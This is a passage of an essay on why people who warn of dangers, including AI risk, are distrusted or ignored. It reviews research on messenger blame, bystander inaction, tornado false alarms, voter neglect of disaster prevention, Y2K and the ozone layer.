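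Participants even suspected the messenger of wanting them to fail. In one experiment, they could win 50 cents by guessing whether the main headline in the next day's *Wall Street Journal* would have an odd or even number of words. Those who learned from a research assistant that they had guessed wrong were more likely to think she had hoped they would. Participants disliked a messenger less when they knew that the messenger meant well.

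No one appears to have independently replicated these experiments yet, but there is related evidence from medicine. *Physicians' Lived Experience of Breaking Bad News in Clinical Practice* (2023) cites several studies in which recipients of bad news tended to blame the messenger and suspect bad intentions. It also describes people's preference for passing on good news, which psychologists call the MUM effect (short for "minimizing unpleasant messages"), and notes that physicians often soften a grave diagnosis to preserve hope. If people who warn about AI soften their messages in the same way, listeners may underestimate the danger even when they don't dismiss the warning.

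But a messenger differs from a warner in two ways that could matter. The person who reads out a losing number can't help the listener, whereas a warner describes a harm that the listener may still avoid, which should make the warner more welcome. But a warner usually chose to speak, so a listener might sensibly ask why an activist, a rival firm or a former employee decided to raise an alarm, while it would be absurd to suspect a research assistant of wishing for an odd number of words in a headline.

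### People whose example implies a reproach

Some people cause resentment without saying anything. Minson and Monin (2011), in *Do-Gooder Derogation*, asked meat-eaters to write down the words that came to mind when they thought of vegetarians, and 47% wrote at least some negative ones. The words were more negative when participants expected vegetarians to feel more superior. In a second experiment, participants who considered how vegetarians would judge them before rating vegetarians gave lower ratings than those who considered it afterward.

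The second experiment matters more because the researchers changed only the order of the questions. It suggests that expecting a reproach causes some of the dislike, rather than merely accompanying it. Still, slightly more than half of the participants in the first experiment wrote nothing negative about vegetarians.

*Derogation of Morally-Motivated Minorities*, a conference poster by Judge, Fernando and Tan (2019), reported on reactions to an imaginary vegan. Participants expected more reproach and gave lower ratings when the vegan spoke of moral duty than when the vegan spoke of consequences. Men expected more reproach than women and gave lower ratings. This is a small reason for someone warning about a danger to say "this pipe will leak" rather than "you have a duty to fix this pipe", though a finding about vegans may not carry over to engineers.

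A vegetarian who says nothing about meat still implies that other people could give it up. An employee who resigns over safety may have the same effect on colleagues who stay, because they can guess what she thinks of their work. If they call her self-righteous, it may be because they resent the implied judgement, and the label is little evidence of whether the product is safe. She may also really be self-righteous, and Minson and Monin's design can't show how often people are right to expect such judgement.

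The critic's group also matters. Howe and colleagues summarise research showing that whether people consider or reject criticism of their group depends on the motives they attribute to the critic. *Beneficial effects of communicating intentions when delivering moral criticism* (2024) reports an experiment in which participants found negative feedback on selfish decisions more unfair when it came from someone outside their group than from a fellow member. When the critics stated their intentions, the researchers no longer found a reliable difference, although this alone doesn't prove that stating intentions removed it. The messengers in John and colleagues' research likewise lost less favour when recipients knew that the messengers meant well.

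### Smoke in the waiting room

People can also notice a danger and not warn anyone. *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latané and Darley, 1968) describes an experiment in which male students filled in a questionnaire in a small room while the researchers pumped smoke through a wall vent. Of the 24 students who were alone, 18 (75%) reported the smoke. Ten others each sat with two accomplices of the researchers, who looked up at the smoke, shrugged and went on writing. Only one of those ten reported it before the experiment ended after six minutes. The other nine coughed, waved the smoke away from their papers and kept working.

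In another version, three real participants sat together, and someone reported the smoke in three of the eight groups. If each participant had been as likely to report it as a student alone (75%) and had decided independently, someone would have reported it in about 98% of groups.

The students who stayed put later told the researchers they had not thought there was a fire. Some took the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Each student saw that the others were calm and took this as evidence that nothing was wrong, and the others may have been doing the same with him. This inference can be reasonable, because calm companions often know something, but it fails when everyone is calm only because the others are.

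The experiment shows that silence in a group is poor evidence of safety, and that people can keep quiet even when their jobs are not under threat. A worried employee whose colleagues carry on as usual may decide that she has misunderstood the problem. Fear of looking foolish could add to this, but the students' explanations were mostly about what they thought the smoke was. The experiment did not measure how people judge someone who raises an alarm, and nobody in the room mocked anyone.

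The original groups were very small, and all the participants were young men at one university. However, a review by Fischer and colleagues (2011), which pooled studies with more than 7,000 participants, also found that people are less likely to help when others are present. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, perhaps because they are easier to recognise. The smoke-filled room experiment therefore applies better to a slow or ambiguous danger than to an obvious fire.

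### Warnings that earn credit

Mentioning a danger can make a writer seem more competent, according to *Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence* (Boyer and Parren, 2015). In the first experiment, participants read pairs of descriptions that differed mainly in one sentence, then chose which writer was more competent. In a pair about a trek through the Amazon, one writer mentioned leeches that could cause deep burns, and the other mentioned colourful birds and flowers. Of the participants, 73% chose the writer who mentioned leeches and 22% chose the other. The split was 69% to 26% for a computer program that might damage a hard disk, and 56% to 41% for a stew that might turn bitter.

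The stew result is weaker than the researchers' test makes it look. Participants could also answer "don't know", so the researchers assumed that each author would get one third of the answers by chance. But hardly anyone chose that option, and 56% to 41% in a group of 111 is not clearly different from an even split.

Boyer and Parren also tested whether any unpleasant sentence makes an author seem frank. They replaced the mention of birds and flowers with a remark about the region's poverty, and made similar changes to the other texts. Participants still preferred the author who mentioned a danger, by roughly 71% to 25%, 73% to 24% and 61% to 35%. In a third experiment, participants showed no preference when both texts seemed to convey about the same danger, but 67% chose the author who warned that a washing machine could damage delicate fabrics.

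In a fourth experiment, participants read the descriptions one after the other and rated how useful each was. They rated the warning higher only when they had already read a similar text that did not mention the danger. Among texts read first, the average rating was 5.4 out of 7 for the one with the danger and 5.5 for the one without. In the Dutch experiments on prevention, people's order of preference also depended on whether they could compare. A lone warner may therefore get no credit for competence.

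In the fifth experiment, 68 participants again judged the author who mentioned a danger to be more competent but less pleasant. Their judgements of honesty were mostly close to chance. The researchers excluded many participants in each experiment for reading too fast, and all the participants were American users of an online marketplace for small tasks. Boyer and Parren acknowledge that the dangers were trivial, but they suspect that serious dangers would have the same effect or a stronger one.

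People also believe statements about hazards more readily than statements about benefits. Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014), in *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, wrote ten statements in two versions. One version stressed the chance of harm and the other the matching chance of a good result, just as one can say either that 5% of heart attacks kill or that 95% do not. Each of 202 American volunteers read only one version of each statement and rated how likely it was to be true, from 1 to 7. The average was 4.74 for hazards and 4.34 for benefits. When the researchers repeated this with 977 people, the averages were 4.59 and 4.16.

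Benjamin Hilbig had already found a similar difference with German participants. Fessler and colleagues did not know of his work when they ran their studies, so the two findings are independent. Earlier research on technology had also found that people are more likely to believe reports that a product is dangerous than reports that it is safe. That comparison is closer to a dispute between someone who warns and someone who reassures.

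Fessler and colleagues explain the effect by how much harm each kind of mistake does, much as Nesse explained needless fear. When a claim is about a benefit, neither believing it wrongly nor doubting it wrongly is reliably the worse mistake, so people have less reason to be credulous. People who saw the world as more dangerous believed more of the claims about hazards, though the link was very weak.

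Fessler and colleagues then looked at stories that had already spread. Student coders judged 220 urban legends and found a hazard in 78% of their judgements and a benefit in 24%. For supernatural beliefs from 60 cultures, the figures were 62% and 42%. The researchers acknowledge that hazards may dominate such stories partly because frightening tales are memorable. But the legends were false by their definition. If people believe warnings too easily, some of those who dismiss a warning are correcting a real bias, and a warning's wide spread does not show that it is sound.

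### What could reconcile the findings

Distinguishing competence from likeability resolves part of the conflict. Boyer and Parren's participants thought the author who mentioned leeches was more knowledgeable but less pleasant. This distinction can't explain everything, however, because Warren notes that participants in one of John and colleagues' experiments also judged bearers of bad news to be less competent.

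A better explanation may be that people credit a speaker with competence when she seems to have found a danger, but not when she only reports a loss. The author who mentioned leeches appeared to know something that the other author didn't, whereas the assistant who read out a losing number had shown no knowledge. That would favour a researcher who discovers a fault over a spokesperson who announces it.

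What listeners would have to give up to heed a warning probably matters too. It is easy to avoid pressing the control keys while a program installs, harder to give up meat, and harder still to accept that one's own work may be dangerous. The studies of vegetarians and of leeches differ in too many other ways to prove that this sacrifice makes the difference. Researchers could test it directly by giving two groups of factory workers the same warning about a chemical and telling only one group that heeding it would close their plant. If that group rated the warner lower, the researchers could attribute the difference to what the workers stood to lose. They would still have to find out whether the workers disliked her, disbelieved her, or both.

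Another difference is that a person who warns about a new technology often faces someone equally qualified who says the danger is exaggerated. The second author in Boyer and Parren's experiment left out the leeches but never denied that there were any, so a reader who learned of them could easily think her careless. None of these experiments measured how listeners judge two people who disagree in this way.

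None of these experiments tested the full sequence that the preparedness paradox describes, in which someone warns of a harm, people act, the harm doesn't occur, and observers then judge whether the warner exaggerated. Researchers could test it by combining elements of existing experiments. They could describe a warning and the precautions that followed, tell every participant that no harm occurred, and tell only some of them that similar places without precautions had suffered badly. If those participants rated the warner more highly than the others did, this would show that evidence about what would have happened without precautions can protect a warner's reputation.

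None of the warnings in these experiments was about AI. Researchers have tested messages about AI risk in separate studies, where listeners can't check whether the danger is real by looking for it.

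## Elections, budgets and false alarms outside the laboratory

Dutch train passengers gave the inventor of a cure more credit than the inventor of a preventive course, but their answers had no practical consequences. American voters face a similar choice with real consequences. The federal government spends money on preparing for natural disasters and on relief afterwards, and the amounts vary widely between places and years, so researchers can check whether a president's party gains votes where the government has spent more.

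### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, did this for about 3,100 counties and the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each county they recorded the vote, the damage from disasters such as storms, floods and earthquakes, and federal spending on relief and preparedness in the three years before the election. Relief included payments to farmers for lost crops and grants for clearing debris. Preparedness included flood control, planning for earthquakes and hurricanes, and training for emergency crews.

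Counties that often flood may vote differently from others for reasons unrelated to disasters. Healy and Malhotra therefore compared each county with itself at other elections, adjusting for national swings, the amount of damage and the previous local result for the president's party. They could then see whether that party did unusually well in a county that had received unusually generous relief before the election.

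An increase in disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person went with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in the vote for the president's party. Across the country, this works out at about $27,000 in relief for each extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect. The uncertainty in that estimate allows for a gain of only about 0.1 points from the same increase, so noisy data can't explain the lack of a reward as large as the one for relief. Voters didn't reliably punish preparedness spending either, so the result doesn't show that presidents who paid for floodwalls got a reputation for exaggerating the danger of floods.

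Voters rewarded only the relief that went directly to individuals. Money for clearing a town's debris earned no more votes than money for its levees. Voters' apparent preference for relief over preparedness may therefore partly be a preference for direct payments over public works. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, which is too little to show whether voters would reward grants to families for things like storm shutters.

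Healy and Malhotra then estimated what this indifference costs. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two presidential terms reduced damage in the next term by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion a term, so the increase prevented about $49.4 million in damage. It cost about $6.7 million, so each dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage in that term. Because levees last longer than one term, Healy and Malhotra also counted later savings, assuming 4% interest and 6% wear a year, which raised the estimate to about $15 per dollar.

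Other researchers often repeat the $15 figure, but it is imprecise. The margin of error around the $7.37 runs from about $1.60 to $13, though even the low end is more than the dollar spent. The estimate is also an average over everything the government paid for. Healy and Malhotra acknowledge that if officials chose the most urgent projects first, the next dollar would save less than the average one.

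The government's budgets followed the votes. Between 1985 and 2004 it spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Relief spending rose from $5.00 per person in the three years before the 1988 election to $68.18 in the three years before the 2004 election. Excluding grants to fire departments that were mostly a response to terrorism, preparedness spending fell from $1.41 to $0.53. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) told Healy and Malhotra that this was partly because critics of its response to disasters such as Hurricane Andrew had focused on its failures to help victims afterwards.

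### Why votes may not reveal what people want

Healy and Malhotra studied how people voted and concluded that voters "seem interested only in the cure". But votes are an imperfect measure of what people want, because a voter who would gladly reward a new floodwall can't do so if she never hears that anyone built it.

They tested several other explanations. Projects that began and ended within one president's term earned no more votes, so the problem didn't seem to be that voters don't know which president to thank for a project that takes many years. Nor did voters seem to remember only the most recent spending, since spending in the final year had about the same effect as spending over three. Larger projects did no better than small ones. The researchers couldn't test whether news coverage was the explanation, because they had no measure of it.

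A disaster might also reveal who had prepared for it, as a hurricane does in the model by Ashworth and colleagues. Healy and Malhotra tested for this by letting the effect of earlier preparedness spending vary with the damage a county later suffered. They found no sign that heavier damage made voters more grateful for the spending. The test isn't clean, because a president of the other party had sometimes spent the earlier money.

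For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, the political scientists Martin Gilens, Tali Mendelberg and Nicholas Short surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to put disaster prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Most Republicans, most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also put prevention first. The 2023 survey again found a strong preference for prevention, though support for spending more on it had fallen by 6.6 points as the Covid-19 pandemic receded.

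People often agree with a worthy idea in a survey without having thought about it, so the researchers tested how firm these opinions were. They first asked respondents what came to mind about spending on disasters, without mentioning prevention or relief, and 30% brought up prevention, almost as many as the 33% who brought up relief. Later they presented nine reasons for putting prevention first and ten for putting relief first. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for putting prevention first averaged 0.80 among people who had read only the reasons for it, and 0.72 among people who had also read the reasons against it. The figures for relief were 0.61 and 0.55. Counterarguments weakened both positions slightly and left the gap between them almost unchanged.

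The researchers also asked respondents to imagine a governor running for re-election who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for either prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 points with more spending on prevention and 1.5 points with more spending on relief. This is close to the opposite of what Healy and Malhotra found, but respondents had just read what the governor had done. Few real voters know as much about a governor's flood defences, and a real governor's opponents would bring up the taxes.

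Election results provide some support for the survey. The researchers found 12 state ballot measures between 1990 and 2022 that dealt only with disaster preparedness. Legislatures had put 11 of these to voters at general elections, and voters passed nine, or 82%. Over a similar period, voters passed 75% of all measures that legislatures put to them at general elections. With so few cases, one more defeat would have lowered the rate for preparedness measures to 73%. The results suggest that voters are about as willing to pay for prevention as for other things on the ballot, but don't show that they are more willing.

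Some of these votes came soon after a disaster. In January 2005, experts described the flood defences of California's Central Valley as a "ticking time bomb". According to Healy and Malhotra, large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans later that year. In 2006, 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control, and supporters cited Katrina in their ballot argument. Even in Los Angeles County, which most of the money would not protect, 67% voted in favour.

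This kind of attention may not last. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters called hurricane protection their top concern. The two questions differed slightly, but the drop is large.

### Two readings of 48 million dollars

Researchers can also read the same survey answer in opposite ways. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. Among those who received no further information, the median respondent gave $48 million to preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino could rule out a true median of $50 million, and they read the result as a slight public preference for relief. Gilens and his colleagues compared the $48 million with actual government spending.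 By Bechtel and Mannino's count, federal authorities spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010, so an almost even split would be a large shift towards preparedness.

The second reading is a better guide to policy, but the question is a weak test of enthusiasm. Someone with no opinion might divide the money roughly in half, and the question did not tell respondents how unevenly the real budget was divided. In a separate question, Bechtel and Mannino described a dam that would cost $2 million and prevent about $20 million of flood damage. More than 30% of respondents opposed it or were indifferent.

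Information about how well prevention works modestly increased support for it. Respondents who read that more investment in preparedness could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion gave preparedness about $5 million more than those who had not read this. Having lived through a disaster made no reliable difference, whether measured by respondents' own reports or by records of damage in their county. This doesn't fit the expectation that people learn the value of prevention from experience, but living through a flood doesn't teach people how much a levee would have helped.

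### Prevention that voters don't hear about

State legislators appear to misjudge what the public wants from disaster spending. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 study of both groups by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor. Legislators typically thought the public cared more about relief, and they put relief first because they expected it to help them win re-election. Voters wanted more money for both relief and preparedness. After learning what their state spent and what past disasters had cost it, respondents on average wanted about six times the current spending on each. They did not have to pay for the increases they chose, so the figure is better evidence that voters value both than of how much tax they would pay.

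The survey results and the election results are compatible if the public values prevention but doesn't hear about it. Relief follows a disaster that reporters are already covering, and a farmer who receives a cheque knows what the government did for her. A stronger levee is rarely news unless it fails. Voters can't reward work they don't know about, so politicians who study election results conclude that voters don't care about prevention. They then spend less on it and have little reason to publicise what they do spend. Voters still don't hear about prevention, so politicians go on believing that voters don't care, much as the managers Repenning and Sterman described went on believing that their workers were lazy.

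If this explanation is right, prevention should win votes when people can see it. In the late 1990s, FEMA's Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and community leaders. The Democrats held the presidency, and between the 1996 and 2000 elections their vote share changed by 1.9 points more in their favour in these communities than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this result only suggestive, because the communities may have differed from other places in ways the study couldn't control for. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the same day that an earthquake struck the Seattle area. Some people credited Project Impact with limiting the damage.

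Airport security fits the same pattern, as Bueno de Mesquita's model of counterterrorism would predict. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the government invested heavily in protecting passenger jets, and travellers could see the result.

Larger projects earned no more votes, which counts somewhat against the explanation, but even a large drainage scheme can go unreported. A state could test the explanation better by sending letters about a finished levee to a random half of the households it protects, then asking both halves how they voted. Publicity can also hurt the party in power. The government sent more than $94.8 billion in relief to the Gulf Coast after Katrina, yet the Republicans lost heavily in 2006 and 2008, perhaps because news coverage had focused on the mishandled first response.

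Governments may spend so little on prevention for reasons besides lack of publicity. Disaster victims know who they are and can demand help together, but the people a levee will save don't know they need it. Distrust of politicians' motives may also matter, as in Gailmard and Patty's model. Survey respondents did not find the risk of corruption an especially good reason to prefer relief, but they were thinking about prevention in general. It is easier to suspect a particular mayor whose friend works in construction. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party*, Short tells officials that voters are unlikely to punish spending on prevention if it isn't wasteful, has support from both parties and comes with a clear explanation. Those conditions are hard to meet, and voters can't easily check whether the spending is wasteful.

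None of this research examined how voters see the people who do preventive work. In a reply to a blog post, *Experts and the politics of disaster prevention*, Mendelberg notes that about 12,000 Americans work as emergency management directors, mostly for state and local governments. She has heard anecdotally that experts on prevention wish they had more influence, which is a complaint about being overlooked. Nothing in the election data suggests that voters consider them alarmists.

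### Tornado warnings and the boy who cried wolf

A person who issues public warnings is much more exposed to that accusation. In the fable, a boy raises so many false alarms about a wolf that nobody comes when a real one appears. Tornado forecasters worry about a similar "cry wolf" effect, because most of their warnings are false alarms. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) puts the false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that are false alarms, at 74% over the preceding five years.

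The false-alarm ratio for tornado warnings varies across the United States. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Simmons and Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher ratios, even after allowing for the strength of the tornado, how common tornadoes were and how much notice people had. Trainor and colleagues summarise this work as showing that a high regional ratio raises the likelihood of death and injury by 29 to 40%.

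But casualty counts don't show whether people ignored the warnings. Regions with many false alarms may also have flimsier houses or fewer places to shelter, and statistical controls may not capture every such difference. Earlier research on hurricanes and floods had mostly found that false alarms did not make people less responsive.

Trainor and colleagues telephoned households in the weeks after 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010 and completed 804 interviews about what people had done. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action, which supports Simmons and Sutter. Yet a county's actual ratio did not predict how common people there thought false alarms were. People therefore seemed to respond to the false-alarm rate without perceiving it accurately. They may pick up habits from neighbours who have stopped taking shelter,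 or the counties may differ in some other way that explains both the false alarms and the behaviour. Only 11% of the households in the sample took part, and those who did were older than the local population and more often female and white.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, did not find the same effect. They analysed surveys of about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States, where the average false-alarm ratio for tornado warnings in respondents' counties was about 87 or 88%. Respondents estimated it at 39% on average, and their estimates were unrelated to the true figures. The true ratio also did not predict whether they reported taking protective action. For about 30% of respondents, every warning in their county over five years had been a false alarm. The ratio therefore had little room to rise further, which makes an effect harder to detect.

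Surprisingly, people who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to report taking action. Lim and colleagues take this as a sign that fears about public complacency may be exaggerated. But cause and effect could run the other way, because someone who goes to the basement at every warning has more reason to notice when no tornado comes.

False alarms also caused less resentment than the fable suggests. When a tornado failed to appear, respondents reported much more relief and gratitude than they felt during the warning, and no more anger. 57.9% agreed that false alarms made them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow instructions, while 44.3% agreed that false alarms made them more critical. Some evidently agreed with both, and people can be critical of a warning and still take shelter. But these are people's own predictions, and few would tell a researcher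 that they plan to ignore a tornado warning.

A cry-wolf effect for tornadoes is therefore plausible but not established. The two studies that support it used casualties and recent behaviour, which are better evidence than people's predictions about themselves. Even if the effect is real, forecasters can't simply warn less. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that forecasters have raised their threshold for warning, which reduces false alarms but makes missed tornadoes more likely. According to Lim and colleagues, Ripberger and colleagues found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered trust in the National Weather Service, and that people with less trust were less inclined to respond to future warnings.

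### Warnings without a date

Critics also accuse people who warn about AI of crying wolf, and the tornado research may help explain how such a reputation forms. The National Weather Service does not tell the public when a warning was a false alarm, so people estimate its record from what they happen to notice, and they do so badly. If they can't estimate the record of an agency that warns them several times a year, they are unlikely to accurately track predictions by dozens of researchers, executives and campaigners. They may also blame one person for another's failed prediction.

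People also disagree about what a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41% of respondents described a reasonable forecast that did not come true. Another 35% described an alarm without good cause, and a few of these thought that forecasters were lying. People who chose the harsher definition tended to think false alarms were more common. If people explain their reasons and uncertainty when they give a warning, others might be more likely to see it as reasonable rather than groundless if it does not come true, although none of these studies tested this.

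The comparison is much weaker in other respects. A tornado warning names a place and a time, so anyone can tell by the next morning whether it came true. A warning that AI could cause a catastrophe within decades can't yet be a false alarm in this sense. Forecasters can also calculate from thousands of past warnings that about one in four comes true. No such figure exists for an event that has never happened, so a listener has to judge the argument or how far to trust the person making it. Heeding some warnings about AI would also mean giving up products or profits for years, whereas heeding a tornado warning usually means a short time in the basement. People who put up with many false alarms about tornadoes may therefore have less patience with false alarms about AI.

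Unlike a tornado warning, which doesn't affect whether the tornado comes, a warning about AI can also prevent what it predicts, if it leads a company to withdraw a dangerous system.

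## Four cases from computing, the environment and public health

Warnings about the year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, led companies and governments to spend vast sums on repairs beforehand. Almost nothing serious then happened. People who think the dangers of AI are exaggerated cite Y2K as a needless panic, while others treat it as the standard example of the preparedness paradox. There is evidence for both readings because some repairs were much more useful than others.

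### Y2K and the repair bill

Early programmers recorded years with two digits to save storage space, which was then expensive. A pension program that calculated ages by subtracting years would work correctly until the end of 1999. In 2000, it would subtract 40 from 0 and give the age of someone born in 1940 as minus 40. Many programmers had assumed that nobody would be using their software by then, but banks, insurers and payroll offices were still using it.

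The warnings soon went beyond pensions. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, recalls fears of power cuts, failing water supplies and the loss of bank records of savings and debts. The Australian economist John Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, describes how people extended a plausible claim about old mainframe computers to personal computers, and then to lifts, vending machines and anything else with a chip in it. A few writers predicted the end of the world as people knew it.

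Some officials were much calmer. The U.S. Department of Commerce judged that Y2K would not affect national output for long. The Australian Treasury thought the greatest immediate threat was a loss of business and consumer confidence, according to The Canberra Times. So the people who later looked foolish for worrying about Y2K had predicted very different things.

Estimates of the worldwide cost of Y2K repairs usually run from $300 billion to $600 billion. John Koskinen, the White House's Y2K coordinator, called those figures "pretty much guesses" in a January 2000 interview and thought $200 billion more likely (US Department of State, *What Happened to Y2K?*, 2000). About half of that was spent in the United States. Even the lower figure overstates the cost of fixing dates, because it includes replacing old systems that many organisations would have replaced within two or three years anyway.

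*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, lists many reported failures. About 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down, $50 million in Medicare payments arrived a day late, and an American military satellite system lost its ground processing. In the far east of Russia, a boiler pump failed and 8,900 people lost their heating. The committee could not verify every report or be sure that Y2K was the cause. Some of the trouble came from the repairs, as when a Florida county sent out utility bills a month late because of changes meant to fix the dates.

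The list is probably incomplete, since a company that can repair a fault quietly has no reason to announce it. Official reports from 32 countries, including Australia, Germany and Britain, mentioned no incidents, although reliable news services had reported some there. According to the Deseret News, Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the committee, told the Senate that many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their problems.

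One failure did serious harm and took months to discover. A computer at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield helped to estimate pregnant women's risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome, which rises with the mother's age. From January 2000 it got their ages wrong. The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* reports that about 150 women received incorrect results. Four of them gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome after the hospital told them their risk was low, and two others had late abortions. This is a small example of what happened when an organisation failed to protect its software against the bug.

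### The verdict of hoax

On 6 January 2000, Rankin (2000) noted in the New Zealand newspaper column *Rankin On Thursday* that some people were already calling the Y2K scare a conspiracy by computer consultants. Seventeen years later, the page announcing a lecture by Thomas still described this belief as widespread.

Quiggin (2009), in *An echo of Y2K*, recalls that self-described climate sceptics mostly went along with the Y2K effort while it was under way, but made scepticism about Y2K a regular part of their rhetoric once the date had passed quietly. The Institute of Public Affairs, an Australian think tank, began doing so on 15 January 2000. This change looks like the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found in the laboratory, although the quiet New Year was also real evidence about the risk.

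There is little evidence that the people who warned about Y2K were lying. Many suppliers gave away the software patches that fixed the fault, which makes fraud less likely. But at least one insider let others believe in a danger that he did not believe in himself. The management scholar Stuart Umpleby tells of the manager of a large British Y2K project who expected the effects to be small. He did not tell his worried superiors, because he needed their support to get the repairs made. He was not selling anything, and he may have been right that the repairs were worth doing.

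### Quiggin's case that most of the money was wasted

Quiggin makes a better criticism than the hoax theory, and he can't be accused of hindsight because he had published his doubts in 1999. He accepts that the fault was real and that vital systems needed vigorous repair. He argues that for nearly everything else, organisations should have waited to see what broke and then fixed it, as they do with other software faults, an approach he calls "fix on failure".

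His main evidence is that Italy, Germany and several other countries did little to prepare and still came through without serious trouble, as did millions of small businesses and schools. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated late that year that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. A British task force had advised travellers to avoid all of these countries for five weeks around the New Year.

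Quiggin also argues that there was already evidence in 1999 of how serious the problem would be. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, some of them badly prepared, and no critical system failed. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of all Y2K failures would occur in 1999, which implies about twice as many in 2000. Since there had been no critical failures in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero, even without further repairs.

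That conclusion is a little too confident. If failures occur independently, a year in which three are expected will have none about 5% of the time. The absence of critical failures in 1999 was therefore compatible with perhaps five or six in 2000. But five or six failures would not have brought down an economy, so this correction gives little support to predictions of collapse.

Quiggin thinks nobody stopped the spending because managers' incentives were lopsided. A manager who recommended waiting would get little thanks for the money saved and might face blame or a lawsuit if anything broke, while recommending that everything be checked carried almost no risk, because a quiet New Year could always pass for a success. Koskinen described the same incentive when he remarked that a company whose systems had failed could hardly have defended itself by pointing to its savings.

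This complicates the claim that people who warn suffer for it. Inside large organisations before 2000, sceptics took the social risk, rather than the people who warned. Y2K also did not obviously ruin the careers of the people who had led the repairs. Koskinen went on to other senior posts and later ran the US tax agency.

### The reply, and which claims survive

Defenders of the repairs reply that Italy and the small firms had less to fix, and that others had done much of the work for them. Many power and telephone systems in poorer countries still used analogue controls, which did not depend on the year. Small firms often ran standard software for which the supplier provided a fix. Multinational companies also repaired systems abroad. Motorola, for instance, helped its Asian suppliers look for faults and paid overtime to staff who kept paging and radio networks running in Italy.

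Late starters also knew which checks they could skip. Koskinen's favourite example was the lift. Engineers at first feared that lifts would stop, but after about a year of testing they found no problem, so nobody who started later had to check them. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3% of embedded chips, the small processors built into machinery, to fail. Tests at the end of 1999 pointed to a rate of 0.001%, according to the Senate committee. If the world had 30 billion chips, the low end of Koskinen's estimate, the expected number of failures fell from at least 600 million to about 300,000.

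Quiggin answers both points. Italy was a rich country with many computers, and if old software was the danger, countries with older systems should have fared worse. He argues that borrowed knowledge can't explain much if safety really required people to check vast numbers of individual devices. He also asks why Australia didn't borrow too, if borrowing worked so well.

One country can wait for another to test its lifts, but if every country waits, nobody learns whether lifts are safe. The early work was therefore useful in a way that the comparison with Italy leaves out. But this argument justifies only testing a sample of lifts, chips and chemical plants and publishing the results, not checking every device after the results were in.

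The comparison has other weaknesses. In Italy, court computers in Naples and Venice broke down, a court in Bari lost its data for 1999, and about 20 small towns reported problems. Some analysts thought that Denmark and the Netherlands had spent about as much per person as the United States, so Quiggin's contrast between anxious English-speaking countries and relaxed others is too simple. A proper test would compare similar organisations that spent different amounts, and nobody seems to have done a large one. Quiggin complains that Australia accounted for an estimated A$12 billion of spending in a 17-page report that did not try to weigh costs against benefits.

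Large banks and government payment systems almost certainly needed the Y2K repairs. Los Angeles County examined thousands of its systems and, according to Koskinen, estimated that about 60% would have stopped. The county was judging its own project, but engineers can test for the problem by setting a computer's clock forward. Its estimate is therefore better evidence than the fact that little went wrong at New Year. An article in the Gulf Times claims that the whole effort prevented tens of thousands of failures, which is plausible if most were small.

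Koskinen's larger claim, that without the last two years of work "the world as we knew it would end", has much less support and is hard to reconcile with how easily the least prepared countries coped. Quiggin is probably right that much of the money spent on embedded chips and small firms was unnecessary, though nobody can say how much. Without a proper evaluation, people had little reason to change their minds, and 25 years after the event Quiggin observed in *Y2K* that hardly anyone had.

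### The ozone layer and the world avoided

The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the layer. The gases drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Each chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules because it comes out of the reaction unchanged.

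CFC manufacturers disputed the theory for years. In 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica. Two years later, governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which restricted CFCs and similar chemicals. Later amendments ended most production. Chlorine in the atmosphere is now falling, and global ozone has stayed within a few per cent of its 1980 level.

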